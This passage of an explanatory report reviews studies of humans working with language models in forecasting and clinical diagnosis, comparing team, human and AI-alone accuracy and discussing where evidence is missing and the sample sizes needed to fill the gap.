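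Language models narrowed the gap between AI and human forecasters. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and then made forecasts. On questions from forecasting sites, it scored 0.179 and the crowd scored 0.149, where lower is better. A weighted average of their forecasts scored 0.146, slightly better than either alone. The 2024 meta-analysis would lead us to expect this gain, because the AI was weaker than the crowd.

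Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 percent, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. In a separate experiment with 991 participants, people who could consult a language model forecast 24 to 28 percent more accurately than people given a much weaker one. A model instructed to be overconfident helped about as much as one instructed to forecast well, so the benefit may have come partly from having something to discuss the question with.

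People's lead over AI in forecasting has been shrinking. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, while the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Whether people can still improve an AI's forecasts after that depends on how much their forecasts differ from the AI's, as the formula shows.

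All of these questions concern events after the models' training, but many are of a familiar type, such as whether a price will pass a certain level by a certain date. An average over all questions can't show who does better on the rare questions that have no precedent.

### Doctors with language models

In the best-known trial of doctors with a language model, published in 2024, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases to work through in an hour. All the doctors could use their usual resources, and some could also use GPT-4. The scoring guide covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored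 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in written cases. Doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who didn't, and scored about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve on the 2024 result by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. They used the same cases and instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first.

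| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both kinds of team did significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. The AI alone had the highest average, but its lead over the teams was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to show that the teams were as good as the AI. The researchers had planned it to detect a difference of ten points between the two workflows, and it could easily have missed a difference of three.

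Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since 2024 to the design, because GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials. That seems plausible, although the doctors may also have had more practice with chatbots by then. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor answered first, and 3 percent when the AI answered first. The AI apparently followed the doctor's answers, which were part of its input. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the AI's answer before giving it the doctor's diagnoses.

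*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a setting closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with hard-to-diagnose conditions. In some consultations, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses and questions. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. An exploratory comparison found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the AI alone.

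The researchers also examined the consultations in which the AI's main suggestion was wrong. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 55.8 percent of the time with the assistant and 38.8 percent of the time without it, when the AI made its suggestion in the background and doctors didn't see it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the second figure means that doctors and the AI often made the same mistake independently. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant, and doctors in the comparison group couldn't look anything up, though they could in a real surgery.

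Other evidence is too imprecise to settle the question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that qualified for their meta-analysis. Pooled results from two of them suggested that clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, a range that includes both large benefit and large harm. In studies that also tested the AI alone, teams didn't always beat it. A radiology experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found no significant benefit from two formats of advice, a plain answer and a list of possible diagnoses.

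Data from real patients are often harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2 percent of the time. The clinicians saw the list before choosing, so the figure measures agreement with the AI, not accuracy.

The cases in these trials were difficult, but not necessarily unfamiliar to a language model trained on a vast amount of medical writing. None of the trials grouped its cases by how well the training data covered them. The AI systems were versions of GPT-4, which is far behind the best models of autumn 2026. A newer model would probably score higher on its own, leaving doctors fewer errors to correct.

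### Where evidence is missing

The table sorts the comparisons by who was stronger alone and by whether the cases were familiar to the AI.

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI clearly stronger | Teams usually do worse than the AI; freestyle chess in 2005 is an exception | Teams did worse than the AI on short biographies, but by less than on long ones |
| About equal | Results vary, with some small gains for teams | Teams did about as well as the AI on young defendants |
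| Person clearly stronger | Teams usually do better than both | Almost no direct evidence |

The small gains in the middle row include results from experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite. Human–AI teams did better than the AI alone on product reviews and on questions from a law-school admission test. On these tasks, the AI alone was only about two to seven points ahead of people.

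The case for a human in the loop depends most on evidence for the bottom right-hand cell of the table, which the closest studies don't provide. The heart-sound experiment used ordinary recordings, and the child-welfare study didn't measure how accurate the staff or the model would have been alone. The safety-task study tested its routing rules on new sets of questions, but these may have been familiar to the AI.

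There is also very little evidence on how experts perform on unfamiliar cases of any kind, how current frontier models perform under a known shift, or how teams perform when the AI refers unfamiliar cases to real people instead of advising on every case. For creation tasks, there is little evidence even on familiar cases.

One reason for the gaps is the number of cases such a test needs. Suppose a team gives a different answer from the AI on 10 percent of scans and is right on two more scans in every 100. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about

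7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960

scans with known outcomes. (The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection.) If they wanted to compare the number of cancers found, they would need many more, because cancer is rare in screening.

Researchers could use scans from another hospital's archive, taken on a make of scanner whose images the software has never processed. Radiologists with little experience of that scanner would read the scans with and without the software, and the software would also read them on its own.
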